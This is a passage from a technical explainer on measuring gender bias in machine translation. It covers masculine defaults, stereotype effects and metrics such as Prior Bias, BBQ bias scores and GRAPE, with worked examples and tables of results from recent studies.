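An ambiguous sentence has no right answer, but we may still be able to judge a system's choices across many such sentences. Similarly, an employer may have a defensible reason for every appointment and still have a hiring record that needs explaining.

Renduchintala and Williams report a possible masculine default themselves: "my parent is a doctor" was translated into German with the masculine word for doctor. They presumed that masculine forms were the majority in the training data. Their test can't score this sentence because "parent" doesn't state a gender. They explain that systems could not yet handle such sentences consistently, and that most of the target languages lack a settled way of writing gender-inclusive job titles. These are good reasons to investigate such sentences separately, as the researchers recommend, but they don't justify inferring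 a system's default from sentences that state the gender.

Judging a group of translations of ambiguous sentences requires a standard, and people can disagree about which one to use. Some results, such as the masculine translations of "housekeeper" in the Basque study, are lopsided by any reasonable standard. For mechanics, employment figures differ from an even split, so anyone who calls the result biased has to say which standard they are using. Unambiguous tests have a real advantage here, because the source sentence determines the correct gender.

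This advantage is smaller than it may seem, because even when a sentence states a person's gender, scoring the translation requires a convention about which form to use. Renduchintala and Williams note that some French women prefer a masculine job title because they find it more prestigious. To score their test, they had to adopt the rule that a translation should always mark a known gender. Under that rule, a masculine title is an error even for a woman who prefers it.

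Some researchers keep the two kinds of sentence apart and give each its own standard. *FairQE* (2026) does this for quality estimation, in which a program grades a translation without a human translation to compare it with. When the source states the gender, the test is whether the program gives the correct translation a higher grade than the incorrect one. When the source leaves gender open, the test divides the grade of the feminine translation by the grade of the masculine one:

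ratio = grade of the feminine version ÷ grade of the masculine version

The two versions have the same meaning apart from gender, so the ideal ratio between their grades is 1. Nobody needs to decide which version is right, because this standard compares the grades with each other.

### Separate scores in question answering

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier bias test for question answering, also uses separate scores. It contains 58,492 multiple-choice examples about nine kinds of social bias, including gender. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at mathematics. The possible answers are the girl, the boy and "unknown". With only this ambiguous context, "unknown" is correct. A second version removes the ambiguity by adding that one of the two finds the class too easy and the other is afraid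 of failing.

The roles are reversed in half of the examples, so the stereotype gives the right answer exactly half the time. Each context also comes with the opposite question, who is good at mathematics. A model that always answered "the girl" would give one stereotyped and one anti-stereotyped answer per context, so its general preference for that label would not be mistaken for a stereotype about girls and mathematics.

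Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two kinds of context, and they add a bias score for each. In disambiguated contexts, the score is:

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1

It runs from −1, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every answer follows it. A model that always answers correctly scores 0, because half of the correct answers are stereotyped. In ambiguous contexts, Parrish and colleagues calculate the same quantity from the answers to the ambiguous questions and multiply it by the error rate:

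bias = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1]

The extra factor accounts for how often a model gives an unsupported answer. Suppose one model answers "unknown" to 98 of 100 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in the other two, while another follows it in all 100. Both would score 1 without the factor, which lowers the first model's score to 0.02 and leaves the second's at 1. The factor would be misleading in disambiguated contexts, where a model that always follows the stereotype is right half the time. Its score would drop from 1 to 0.5 because half its answers happened to be correct.

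The second formula is simpler than it looks. Every answer other than "unknown" is an error in an ambiguous context, so the number of such answers cancels out. What remains is the version in *BharatBBQ* (2025), an adaptation of the test for India:

bias = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) ÷ all ambiguous questions

The first results showed why one score would not have been enough. UnifiedQA had the highest overall accuracy, at 77.8%, but its wrong answers in ambiguous contexts also followed the stereotype most often, about 77% of the time, compared with 56% for RoBERTa-Base, the least accurate model. Bias scores were much closer to zero in disambiguated contexts, which Parrish and colleagues attribute mainly to the models' higher accuracy there. The c-and-m model predicts the same effect for translation. The models tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the design,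 and *MASCRDM* (2026) reports both accuracies and both bias scores for large language models.

BBQ differs from a translation test in one important respect. Its ambiguous questions do have a right answer, "unknown", and a model can always choose it. The nearest equivalent in translation is neutral wording, which some sentences allow and others make awkward or impossible. When a system has to choose between "el mecánico" and "la mecánica", neither is an error, so there is no accuracy by which to multiply. The simplified formula still works, with masculine and feminine forms in place of the two kinds of answer:

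masculine lead = (masculine forms − feminine forms) ÷ all ambiguous references

For the two invented systems with a masculine default, it gives 90 points, whether they follow 20% of the cues or 90%.

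## Counting masculine and feminine forms when the source gives no cue

To count how often a system chooses masculine or feminine forms, a tester needs many sentences that don't indicate the person's gender. In March 2026, Manna and colleagues produced such sentences by rewriting WinoMT. They called the split between masculine and feminine forms in the translations Prior Bias.

### How Prior Bias works

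The measurement takes five steps:

1. Replace the pronoun in a WinoMT sentence with "they" or "them" and adjust the grammar. "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair" becomes "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair".
2. Have the system translate the new sentence, for example into Italian.
3. Use WinoMT's two programs to find the Italian word for "developer" and its gender.
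4. Discard the sentence if the programs find no gender.
5. Report the percentages of masculine and feminine forms among the remaining sentences.

As in WinoMT's own scoring, only the person the pronoun refers to counts, so Prior Bias ignores the hairdresser.

The fourth step excludes translations with no detected gender, whereas gender accuracy counts them as errors. Suppose a system translates 1,000 sentences and the programs find 700 masculine forms, 200 feminine forms and 100 cases with no gender. Prior Bias is then 77.8% masculine and 22.2% feminine, a masculine lead of 55.6 points. Dividing by all 1,000 sentences would give a lead of 50 points. Prior Bias therefore does not reward a system for often avoiding gender. The method also assumes that "they" works as a neutral cue, which is open to some doubt.

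When translating into Italian, Llama2 used masculine forms 85.3% of the time and TowerInstruct 75.2%, with feminine forms making up the rest. The share of minimal pairs with both sentences right (MPA) was 13.1% for Llama2 and 36.7% for TowerInstruct.

TowerBase, the stage between them, had an MPA of 12.3% and a masculine share of 85.6%, so the additional multilingual training had hardly changed the output. But while TowerBase was producing the occupation, two of its attention heads gave "she" more weight than in Llama2, 0.17 and 0.16 compared with 0.11 and 0.12. Manna and colleagues suggest that the multilingual training made the model better at picking up the pronoun, but that only the training on translation instructions led it to use this information in its output.

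Prior Bias can also be used to check the estimates in the previous section, which inferred each system's default from its errors on sentences with a stated gender. Those estimates ranked the two models correctly but understated the masculine share for both. They gave 80% for Llama2 and 64% for TowerInstruct, 5 and 11 points below the measured figures.

### Better use of cues with a stronger default

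From Llama2 to TowerInstruct, the use of cues improved and the masculine default weakened, but the two do not always go together. Manna and colleagues found a clear counterexample in November 2026. A high MPA therefore does not imply a weaker default, so testers still need ambiguous sentences.

They had the models translate 1,582 minimal pairs, each with a third version containing "they", from English into Italian, Spanish, French and German. They compared two general-purpose models with versions tuned for translation: Llama2 with TowerInstruct, and Gemma2 with GemmaX2 and TowerPlus. Llama2 and TowerInstruct have 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the other three models have 9 billion.

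The table shows the results for the Gemma2 family. Each cell gives the MPA, followed by the masculine share in the sentences with "they".

| Target language | Gemma2 | GemmaX2 | TowerPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10.2% / 85.7% | 43.2% / 78.1% | 64.3% / 89.1% |
| Spanish | 20.4% / 87.4% | 72.2% / 73.4% | 87.0% / 92.8% |
| French | 10.4% / 83.7% | 55.8% / 73.0% | 70.5% / 90.6% |
| German | 23.9% / 86.1% | 68.1% / 69.1% | 79.9% / 89.4% |

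In Spanish, moving from Gemma2 to TowerPlus raised MPA from 20.4% to 87.0%, but it also raised the share of masculine forms used for people whose gender was open from 87.4% to 92.8%. GemmaX2 solved fewer pairs (72.2%), but its masculine share was only 73.4%. In all four languages, TowerPlus had both the highest MPA and the highest masculine share. TowerInstruct was more like GemmaX2, with a masculine share 8 to 10 points below Llama2's.

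This is direct evidence that a model can learn to follow gender cues without losing its masculine default when there is no cue. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus started from the same model and translated the same sentences, and the same programs analyzed the output. Both kinds of training taught the model to follow pronouns, but only one weakened the masculine default. From the MPA figures alone, one would have expected TowerPlus to have the weakest default.

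TowerPlus's masculine share rose modestly, by 3 to 7 points. The increase is probably real, because when Manna and colleagues repeated their Italian measurements of Llama2 and TowerInstruct in November, the masculine shares were only 0.5 and 1.1 points higher than in March. The main conclusion would hold even if the masculine share had stayed at 87% while MPA quadrupled.

A lack of feminine vocabulary cannot explain TowerPlus's default to masculine forms either, since it solved 87% of the Spanish pairs, which require both forms. Slightly more than half of those pairs were about occupations associated with men. TowerPlus can write "la mecánica" when the source has "she", but it uses masculine forms for almost everyone when the source has "they".

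The simple model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how the two Spanish systems would compare on a test of stated gender. If success on one sentence of a pair doesn't depend on success on the other, the published figures are consistent with TowerPlus following about 87% of cues and GemmaX2 about 70%. TowerPlus would then be correct for men 11 points more often than for women, and GemmaX2 14 points more often, so TowerPlus would look slightly fairer. Yet on ambiguous sentences, masculine forms lead feminine ones by 86 points in TowerPlus and by 47 in GemmaX2.

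Manna and colleagues conclude that training for translation strengthens a model's ability to override its assumption about gender, without necessarily weakening the assumption. The texts that models learn from may be one reason. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) reports that human translators mostly used masculine forms for mixed groups and people of unknown gender in sentences selected from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates and their translations. A model that imitated such translations well would use a feminine form for "she" and a masculine one for nearly everyone else.

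### Switching off the connection to the pronoun

Manna and colleagues also ran the attention-head experiment, described earlier for TowerInstruct in Italian, on GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, and in French and Spanish. They switched off up to 20 heads, one after another, starting with the one that attended most to the pronoun.

After each step, they compared the model's probabilities for the masculine and feminine articles, such as "il" and "la" in Italian. The article comes before the noun, so it is the first word that fixes the gender in the translation. They left out German because an article such as "der" is masculine in some grammatical cases and feminine in others.

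The table gives the share of sentences in which the model's preference changed to the wrong gender. The first figure is for sentences with "she" and the second for sentences with "he".

| Model | Italian | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 74.3% / 9.5% | 79.1% / 4.3% | 74.7% / 6.2% |
| GemmaX2 | 49.6% / 8.2% | 51.9% / 8.1% | 51.1% / 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | 27.2% / 0.6% | 27.8% / 1.4% | 19.2% / 0.6% |

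Manna and colleagues had to switch off 4 to 17 heads to reach these figures, always less than 3% of the total. As seen earlier, feminine forms in TowerInstruct's Italian output were far easier to disrupt than masculine ones, and the same asymmetry appears in every model and language.

A masculine default would produce this asymmetry. A model that can no longer use the pronoun falls back on its default. In a sentence with "she", the default is the wrong gender, so the preference changes, but in a sentence with "he" it is already right, so losing the pronoun makes no difference. If the models had no default, losing the pronoun should have affected both kinds of sentence about equally. Manna and colleagues therefore describe feminine forms as a correction that the model makes only when a cue overrides its masculine default.

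Two further observations fit this account. All the models gave "she" more attention on average than "he", as we would expect if the masculine were the default and only "she" had to change it. In speech translation, when Conti and colleagues removed the parts of the audio that carry information about gender, many more feminine forms became masculine than the reverse.

The account remains tentative because of the possible second route for "he" mentioned earlier. The size of the effect also doesn't reliably indicate the strength of the default. TowerPlus had the strongest default of the three models but the fewest changes. Manna and colleagues think its information about gender may be spread over more of the network, so removing a few heads does less damage.

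### Ambiguous references in real speech

In *gENder-IT*, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2021) labelled the nouns and pronouns that refer to people in 695 English sentences from TED talks as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. They did not label words like "mother", whose meaning already includes a gender. The sentences are less artificial than WinoMT's and come with Italian translations. In 2026, Rescigno and colleagues removed the labels and annotated the English sentences again under their ConGA guidelines.

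| Labels on English words | Ambiguous | Masculine | Feminine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gENder-IT, 2021 | 622 (65%) | 190 (20%) | 138 (15%) | 950 |
| ConGA, 2026 | 909 (58%) | 356 (23%) | 294 (19%) | 1,559 |

Most references are ambiguous under both sets of rules, though the exact share depends on which words the annotators label. Each reference counted is a word, and several words can refer to the same person.

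Many ambiguous references can be translated without choosing a masculine or feminine form. "Why did I send her home?" leaves the speaker's gender open, and so does its Italian translation, because no word in it has to agree with the speaker. But if a speaker says a classmate thought they were "a little strident", the Italian has to use either "eccessivo" or "eccessiva". Vanmassenhove and Monti found that 157 of the 695 sentences, or 23%, needed more than one Italian version. Their count includes sentences about groups such as "the kids", even though "i bambini" is the customary form for boys and girls together.

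Rescigno and colleagues translated the English sentences with mBART and TowerInstruct, then compared each person's gender in the source with the gender in the translation.

| Gender in the source → gender in the translation | mBART | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous → masculine | 221 | 215 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 29 | 35 |
| Masculine → masculine | 165 | 173 |
| Masculine → feminine | 2 | 0 |
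| Feminine → feminine | 88 | 104 |
| Feminine → masculine | 25 | 8 |
| No match between source and translation | 493 | 488 |

Each system gave a gender to 250 ambiguous references. TowerInstruct made 86% of them masculine and mBART 88%. When the source stated that a person was a woman and the translation gave her a gender, TowerInstruct got it wrong 7% of the time and mBART 22%. As in the WinoMT experiments, one system followed gender cues clearly better than the other, but its masculine default was not much weaker.

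When the source stated a person's gender, TowerInstruct made only 8 errors in 285 references, whereas its accuracy on WinoMT was 58.6%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since WinoMT counts undetected genders as errors and these percentages leave out the people in the last row. That row covers nearly half of all the people mentioned and includes those for whom the Italian shows no gender.

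One of the scores that Rescigno and colleagues calculated mixes the two kinds of reference. TowerInstruct's precision for masculine forms is only 31.8%, but this figure divides the correct masculine references by all the masculine forms in the translation, including those for people of unstated gender. The low score therefore reflects the system's default to masculine forms far more than its 8 errors.

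A single linguist did the annotation behind these counts, so there is no measure of how often a second linguist would have disagreed. Vanmassenhove and Monti chose the TED sentences by the kind of gender information they contain, so the sentences are not a random sample.

### How common ambiguous references are

Because of that selection, the 58% and 65% figures can't be read as the share of ambiguous references in English generally. Other counts have similar limits.

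*Gender, names and other mysteries* has the largest counts, taken from millions of subtitles and European Parliament sentences with their German, French and Spanish translations. A form of "he" or "she" appears in 11 to 15% of the English subtitles, depending on the language pair, but in only 3.6% of the parliamentary sentences. The researchers also looked for sentences with a likely name in English and gendered wording attached to it in the translation. Between 82 and 94% of these had no "he" or "she" in the English.

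The share of ambiguous references is lower than 82 to 94%. The search treated almost any capitalised word that appeared in both languages as a name, so it also picked up countries and organisations, and it did not look for other cues, such as "mother". The researchers read samples of the sentences without a pronoun, and the gendered wording plausibly referred to the named person in fewer than a third.

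Even tests built on sentences that state a person's gender contain many ambiguous references. In *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024) re-annotated one such test, MT-GenEval, and found that about half of its sentences also mention someone whose gender is ambiguous. They sampled their own training data so that ambiguous references would be about twice as common as masculine ones and twice as common as feminine ones.

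*Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) describes a test set for translation into English in which 70 to 80% of the sentences refer to at least one person whose gender appears only in the English version. The set includes only sentences whose English version marks somebody's gender, which raises this figure.

There seems to be no representative count of ambiguous references. Producing one would require a random sample of the texts people translate, with the surrounding context, and a separate count, for each target language, of the references that force a choice between masculine and feminine forms. The existing figures do show that ambiguous references are too common to treat as exceptions.

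### Results for larger models

The models in these experiments are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so the most capable commercial systems may behave differently.

The Basque test by Murillo and colleagues has 1,827 sentences adapted from WinoMT. English sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" become a single Basque sentence, so nobody has to add "they" to make it neutral. Fifteen systems favoured masculine forms in this test, including the much larger models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

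Size alone therefore does not remove the masculine default. Its strength in these models is harder to judge, because Murillo and colleagues report results by occupation and give no overall split to compare with TowerPlus's 92.8%. They also ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, and a model that reasons for longer might choose differently. All three models date from 2025, and their developers have released more capable ones since.

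### What a single split hides

Prior Bias combines all occupations in one figure, so it can't separate a masculine default from a stereotype preference. The totals for the invented Systems A and B in the first section have the same weakness. In the November test, about half of the sentences are about occupations associated with women and half about occupations associated with men.

GemmaX2's Spanish result, 73.4% masculine, could come from very different systems. These are two invented ones:

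| | Occupations associated with women: masculine / feminine | Occupations associated with men: masculine / feminine | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine default only | 73.4 / 26.6 | 73.4 / 26.6 | 73.4 / 26.6 |
| Masculine default and stereotype | 46.8 / 53.2 | 100 / 0 | 73.4 / 26.6 |

The first system treats nurses and mechanics alike. The second uses feminine forms for just over half of the people in occupations associated with women, but never for mechanics.

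TowerPlus's split in Spanish is more extreme and must come mostly from a masculine default. Even if every feminine form it produced were for an occupation associated with women, it would still have used masculine forms for about 86% of the people in those occupations.

The attention-head experiment gives some evidence of which of the two invented systems GemmaX2 resembles. With 17 heads switched off, GemmaX2 changed from the feminine to the masculine article in 66.6% of the Spanish sentences about women in occupations associated with men, but in only 27.5% of those about women in occupations associated with women. In sentences about men, it changed to the feminine article in 12.6% of those with occupations associated with women and in none of those with occupations associated with men. GemmaX2 seems to rely partly on the stereotype when it loses the information from the pronoun. TowerPlus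 shows little sign of this, since it changed to the masculine article in 18.7% of the sentences about women in occupations associated with men and 20.1% of those about women in occupations associated with women.

GemmaX2's weaker masculine default may therefore be partly due to stereotyped feminine forms. If so, the two models Manna and colleagues tested differ in the kind of bias they have as well as in its strength, and the lower masculine share is not clearly fairer. Separate Prior Bias figures for the two groups of occupations would show whether this is the case.

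## Comparing those counts with a reference distribution

When the English source had "they", GemmaX2 used masculine forms for 73.4% of the people in its Spanish translations. That share is too high if men and women should appear equally often, but too low if it should match the workforce and men hold 90% of the jobs mentioned. To judge the figure, a tester needs a reference distribution, a split between masculine and feminine forms to compare it with.

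### How GRAPE works

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues proposed a measure for this comparison in 2025. GRAPE, short for "Gender RAtio ProbabilitiEs", is the relative difference between a system's share of one gender and the reference share:

GRAPE = (system's share − reference share) ÷ reference share

Each gender has its own score, which is positive if the system uses that gender more often than the reference and negative if less often. The shares leave out translations that express no gender.

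Suppose a system uses masculine forms 96% of the time and the reference is parity, an even split. The masculine score is (96 − 50) ÷ 50, or +0.92, and the feminine score is (4 − 50) ÷ 50, or −0.92. Against parity, the two scores are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and the masculine score is the masculine lead from the earlier sections (96% − 4% = 92 points) written as a fraction.

With any other reference the symmetry disappears. In 2023, more than 90% of the administrative and specialised secretaries in France were women, but most of the systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested used masculine French forms for them more than 80% of the time. With 80% masculine forms and a reference of 10% men, the scores are:

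- masculine: (80 − 10) ÷ 10 = +7.0
- feminine: (20 − 90) ÷ 90 = −0.78

Both scores describe the same gap of 70 percentage points, but the masculine score is about nine times as large because its reference share is one-ninth the size. GRAPE has a minimum of −1, reached when the system never uses the gender, but its maximum depends on the reference. The maximum is 1 against parity, 9 against a reference of 10%, and 99 against a reference of 1%. A large score may therefore be due as much to the gender being rare in the reference as to the system using it unusually often.

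### GAMBIT and the extraction step

Comparing individual occupations requires many ambiguous texts about each one. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues first searched more than 250,000 existing texts, but found suitable ones for only 43 of the 436 detailed groups in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. They then had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the texts. Experts in gender studies, social policy and sociology reviewed them and discarded those that were not fluent or that revealed the person's gender.

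The result, GAMBIT, contains 9,805 English texts, about 22 for each of the 436 groups. They are divided equally among short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations. The statements average about 21 words and the presentations about 118, so many of the texts give a system far more context than a WinoMT sentence does, though none of it determines the gender.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also read the translations, in three steps:

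1. It listed the occupations that the translation named and wrote a short definition of each.
2. A program discarded any occupation that did not appear in the text or whose definition did not fit the classification.
3. Claude labelled each remaining occupation as masculine, feminine or "not clear".

The second step was necessary because the model sometimes inferred jobs that the text did not name. For example, it might extract "customer service representative" from a sentence about a supplier who complained to a call center.

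The researchers tested the procedure on texts with known occupations and genders, 29,415 in each target language. It got both right in 98.3% of the French texts and 99.5% of the Greek ones. A language model had written these texts directly in French or Greek, so the procedure may do less well on clumsy translations.

### Results in French and Greek

The table gives the masculine GRAPE scores for six systems, first against parity and then against labour statistics for France and Greece from 2011 to 2023. EuroLLM is a small language model for European languages, and the two versions of NLLB differ in number of parameters.

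| System | French, parity | French, labour statistics | Greek, parity | Greek, labour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | +0.92 | +0.89 | +0.97 | +0.72 |
| M2M-100 | +0.94 | +0.90 | +0.95 | +0.71 |
| NLLB, 600 million | +0.92 | +0.88 | +0.91 | +0.67 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion | +0.66 | +0.63 | +0.58 | +0.38 |
| EuroLLM | +0.86 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 | +0.87 | +0.83 | +0.92 | +0.67 |

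Google Translate's +0.92 in French means that it used masculine forms for 96% of the people to whom it gave a gender. All six systems strongly favored masculine forms in both languages. The choice of reference makes little difference to the French totals. The scores imply that men hold about 51% of the jobs in the French reference and 57% in the Greek one, so a system with over 90% masculine forms is far from both the reference share and an even split. For a single occupation, such as secretaries, the choice of reference matters a great deal.

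The systems also rarely varied the gender they gave an occupation. On average across systems and languages, 293 of the 436 occupations got the same gender every time, and 374 got one gender in more than 80% of the translations. Only about 30 had a split between 30/70 and 70/30. Chance can't explain this consistency, because a system that chose the masculine with 90% probability in each text, independently of the others, would make all 22 texts about an occupation masculine only about one time in ten. Changing the type of text or the context usually had little effect on the gender.

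The larger NLLB model was the exception, with 91 occupations in the balanced range in French and 93 in Greek, compared with 6 and 5 for Google Translate. But it also agreed least with the other systems, and its choices in Greek had the weakest correlation with the workforce (0.21), so some of its balance may come from inconsistent choices.

### Separating the masculine default from stereotypes

With GAMBIT, the researchers could compare groups of occupations, whereas Prior Bias gives only one total. They grouped occupations using ratings published by the psychologist Eva Shinar in 1975, which run from 1 (most masculine) to 7 (most feminine). They counted ratings below 2.5 as stereotypically masculine, from 3 to 5 as neutral, and above 5.5 as stereotypically feminine. The first two rows of this table show invented systems for comparison, and the others show published scores measured against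 parity.

| Masculine GRAPE | Masculine stereotype | Neutral | Feminine stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine default only (invented) | +0.96 | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| Stereotype preference only (invented) | +1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Google Translate, French | +0.96 | +0.95 | +0.09 |
| Google Translate, Greek | +0.99 | +0.99 | +0.46 |
| M2M-100, French | +0.95 | +0.97 | +0.42 |
| Claude 3.5, French | +0.95 | +0.86 | −0.23 |

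Google Translate's French scores match neither invented system. A system with only a stereotype preference would use masculine forms for about half of the people in occupations without a stereotype, but Google Translate used them for 97.5%, which is the effect of a masculine default. A system with only a masculine default would also use masculine forms for about 97% of the people in feminine-stereotyped occupations, but Google Translate used them for only 54.5%, a drop of 43 points due to the stereotype.

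The other systems also show both biases, in different proportions. In French, Claude 3.5 scored lower than Google Translate for neutral occupations and used mostly feminine forms for occupations with a feminine stereotype, so its default was somewhat weaker and its stereotype preference slightly stronger. The table can't show whether masculine stereotypes have a separate effect, because neutral occupations were already so close to 100% masculine that the percentage could hardly rise.

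### Parity, the workforce or popular opinion

The philosophical basis for choosing a reference is the distinction Deery and Bailey (2022) draw in *The Bias Dilemma* between descriptive accuracy, which means depicting things as they are, and normative correctness, which means acting as one morally should. They imagine a camera that blurs out anything morally objectionable. It would be useless for identifying a robber, because the blurring would remove information that people need for ethical purposes. They see the same dilemma in language technology, where removing bias can discard useful information and leaving it in can perpetuate or amplify the bias.

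Parity is a normative standard. It is appealing because the source text gives no reason to prefer either gender, so an even split adds no assumption about who does which job. It also requires no data and stays the same across countries and years. The objection is that a translator who made half of all miners women would give a misleading picture of mining.

Labour statistics are a descriptive standard, so a system measured against them counts as biased only if its output departs from the gender balance of the workforce. It is not blamed for inequalities it did not create. But a system that matched the statistics would keep presenting nine in ten secretaries as women, which is what people who worry about the cumulative effect of translations object to. The statistics also vary from place to place. French is an official language in many countries, but Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used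 figures only from France.

"Descriptive accuracy" can also mean accuracy about different things. Deery and Bailey note that a language model may place "woman" close to "homemaker", which correctly reflects how people use the words, although nothing in the meaning of "woman" connects the two. Similarly, a translation system could accurately reflect what people write about nurses and engineers but misrepresent who works in those jobs. This is why there is a third reference, popular perception.

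Perception is hard to defend as a moral target, since a system that matched it perfectly would repeat every stereotype. It is more useful for explaining where a system's choices come from. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found that the systems' choices correlated slightly more with Shinar's ratings than with the workforce in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the other was a tie. For Google Translate in French, the correlation was 0.42 with the ratings and 0.36 with the workforce. This is weak evidence, because the differences are small and all the comparisons used the same 59 groups of occupations.

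The standards sometimes agree. If a system uses masculine forms for 80% of French secretaries, that share is too high compared with parity (50%), the workforce (10% men), and presumably popular opinion. The clearest evidence of a masculine default therefore comes from occupations where most workers are women.

### One set of translations, three references

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, compared the same output with several references. They put 742 Hungarian occupations into sentences of the form "ő egy orvos", which can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and translated them into English with Google Translate in April 2020. The translations used "he" for 79% of the occupations and "she" for 21%.

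They rejected parity as a benchmark because most occupations do not have equal numbers of men and women. Instead, they defined bias as the amplification of existing differences. They used the 2011 Hungarian census to represent the source language and 2011 US labour statistics to represent the target language, since the stereotypes in the training texts could come from either society. To measure popular perception, they commissioned a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults, in which 200 people rated each of 100 occupations from very masculine to very feminine.

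A pronoun counted as wrong if it did not match the majority in the reference. The last column of the table, calculated from the published percentages, gives the error rate of a system that always writes "he".

| Reference | Wrong pronoun | Wrong where the majority is female | Wrong where the majority is male | Always "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% | about 40% |
| US labour statistics | 44% | 73% | 22% | about 43% |
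| Hungarian survey | 20% | 50% | 4.5% | about 34% |

The error rate more than doubles when the reference changes from the survey to the US statistics, so a statement like "the system is wrong for 20% of occupations" means little unless the reference is named. Every row shows far more errors when the expected pronoun was "she". Google Translate did no better against the US statistics than a system that always writes "he".

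The rows cover different occupations, because the survey included 100 and the US statistics 239. But for the survey's 100 occupations, 30% of the pronouns were wrong when compared with the census and only 20% when compared with public opinion. Farkas and Németh think this difference is plausible because a system learns from texts, which express people's perceptions, and these change later than the workforce does. Only 20% of the people surveyed said they had based their ratings on the numbers of men and women in each job.

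### Should a system match the split or follow the majority?

Even people who agree on labour statistics can disagree about what a system should do with them. Farkas and Németh judge Google Translate against an "optimal" translator, which always uses the pronoun of the majority. If 60% of the people in an occupation are women, this translator writes "she" every time and gets 40 error points for the men it leaves out. A system that writes "he" gets 60 error points. The bias score is the excess error divided by the smallest possible error:

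bias = (system's error − optimal error) ÷ optimal error = (60 − 40) ÷ 40 = 0.5

A system that always writes "she" gets a perfect score of 0, but not on GRAPE. If the reference is 60% women, the system's 100% feminine forms give it a feminine score of (100 − 60) ÷ 60, or +0.67, because it leaves out men. It would have to write "she" in 60% of its translations and "he" in 40% to score 0 on GRAPE.

The two measures favor different translators. If the people in the texts are a random sample of the workforce, a translator that always writes "she" is right 60% of the time. One that matches the split is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because it often assigns "he" to a woman and "she" to a man. Following the majority is the better guess for a single sentence, but over many sentences it makes every statistician a woman and every carpenter a man, which is a complete stereotype.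 In the journal version of the study, Farkas and Németh (2022) called their translator "real-world oriented" instead of "optimal".

Their score is sensitive to small shares in the same way as GRAPE. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians are women, so translating with "he" gives a bias score of (73 − 27) ÷ 27, or 1.7. The highest score was 173.44, which is possible only if the minority gender makes up less than 1% of the occupation. The median among the wrong translations was 1.01.

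Labour statistics also cover only some of the sentences a tester may want to use. When Farkas and Németh added adjectives to their sentences, the share of translations with "she" fell from 21% to 16% for phrases like "a good doctor", and to 9% for "a very bad doctor". There are no statistics on the gender of very bad doctors, so the researchers could only compare these sentences with the ones without adjectives.

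### What the Basque scores mean

Murillo and colleagues used both GRAPE and correlations in their 2026 test of translation from Basque into Spanish and French. They had GPT-4o translate WinoMT into Basque, then corrected the translations by hand and adapted details such as currencies and emergency numbers. They matched the occupations to July 2025 figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service. Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the occupations from the translations and was 95.5% accurate on 100 sentences the researchers checked.

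They list these five occupations as having both a high share of women and the highest masculine scores in Spanish. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Masculine GRAPE | Highest possible score | Implied share of masculine forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 27.6 | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 12.7 | 98% |
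| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 8.3 | 93% |
| Cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 | 6.6 | over 100% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 6.2 | 95% |

The score for housekeepers is four times the score for hairdressers, even though the systems used masculine forms less often for housekeepers. Housekeepers score higher because the reference share of men is very low, at 3.5% of Basque housekeepers. The Spanish score for cashiers is higher than the maximum the formula can give for that workforce, so one of the two published figures must be slightly wrong. Neither point weakens the main finding, because the systems used masculine forms for at least 85% of the people in these occupations, while at least 86% of the workforce are women.

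The asymmetry also affects the one consistent exception, nurses, who had a feminine score of 0.18 in Spanish. Murillo and colleagues interpret this as very weak feminine over-representation. But a score close to zero is compatible with complete stereotyping. For an occupation with 85% women, a system that always used feminine forms would score only (100 − 85) ÷ 85, or 0.18.

Only ten feminine scores were above 1.0, and most of them came from translation errors or ambiguous words. The highest, 3.09, was for "ertzain" (a Basque police officer), which the system MADLAD-400 often translated as "la Ertzaintza", the feminine name of the police force.

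Correlations instead measure whether a system uses more feminine forms for occupations with more women. GPT-5 had the highest correlation in Spanish, 0.49, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the lowest, 0.19. Additional training on Basque seems to raise the correlation. The larger version of Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.22, while Latxa, a model based on Llama 3.1 and adapted to Basque, had 0.41.

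A high correlation does not rule out a masculine default. Suppose that women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of three occupations, and a system uses feminine forms for 2%, 5% and 8% of the people in them. The correlation is perfect, but the system uses masculine forms for at least 92% of the people in every occupation. GPT-5's choices can therefore correlate with women's share of each occupation more strongly than other systems' choices do and still favor masculine forms overall.

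### Why results need a breakdown by occupation

A pooled GRAPE score can hide stereotyping, just as raw totals can. The invented systems below each translate equal numbers of texts about mechanics and nurses. In this example, 90% of mechanics and 10% of nurses are men. The first two columns of figures give the share of masculine forms, and the last two give the masculine GRAPE for mechanics and then nurses.

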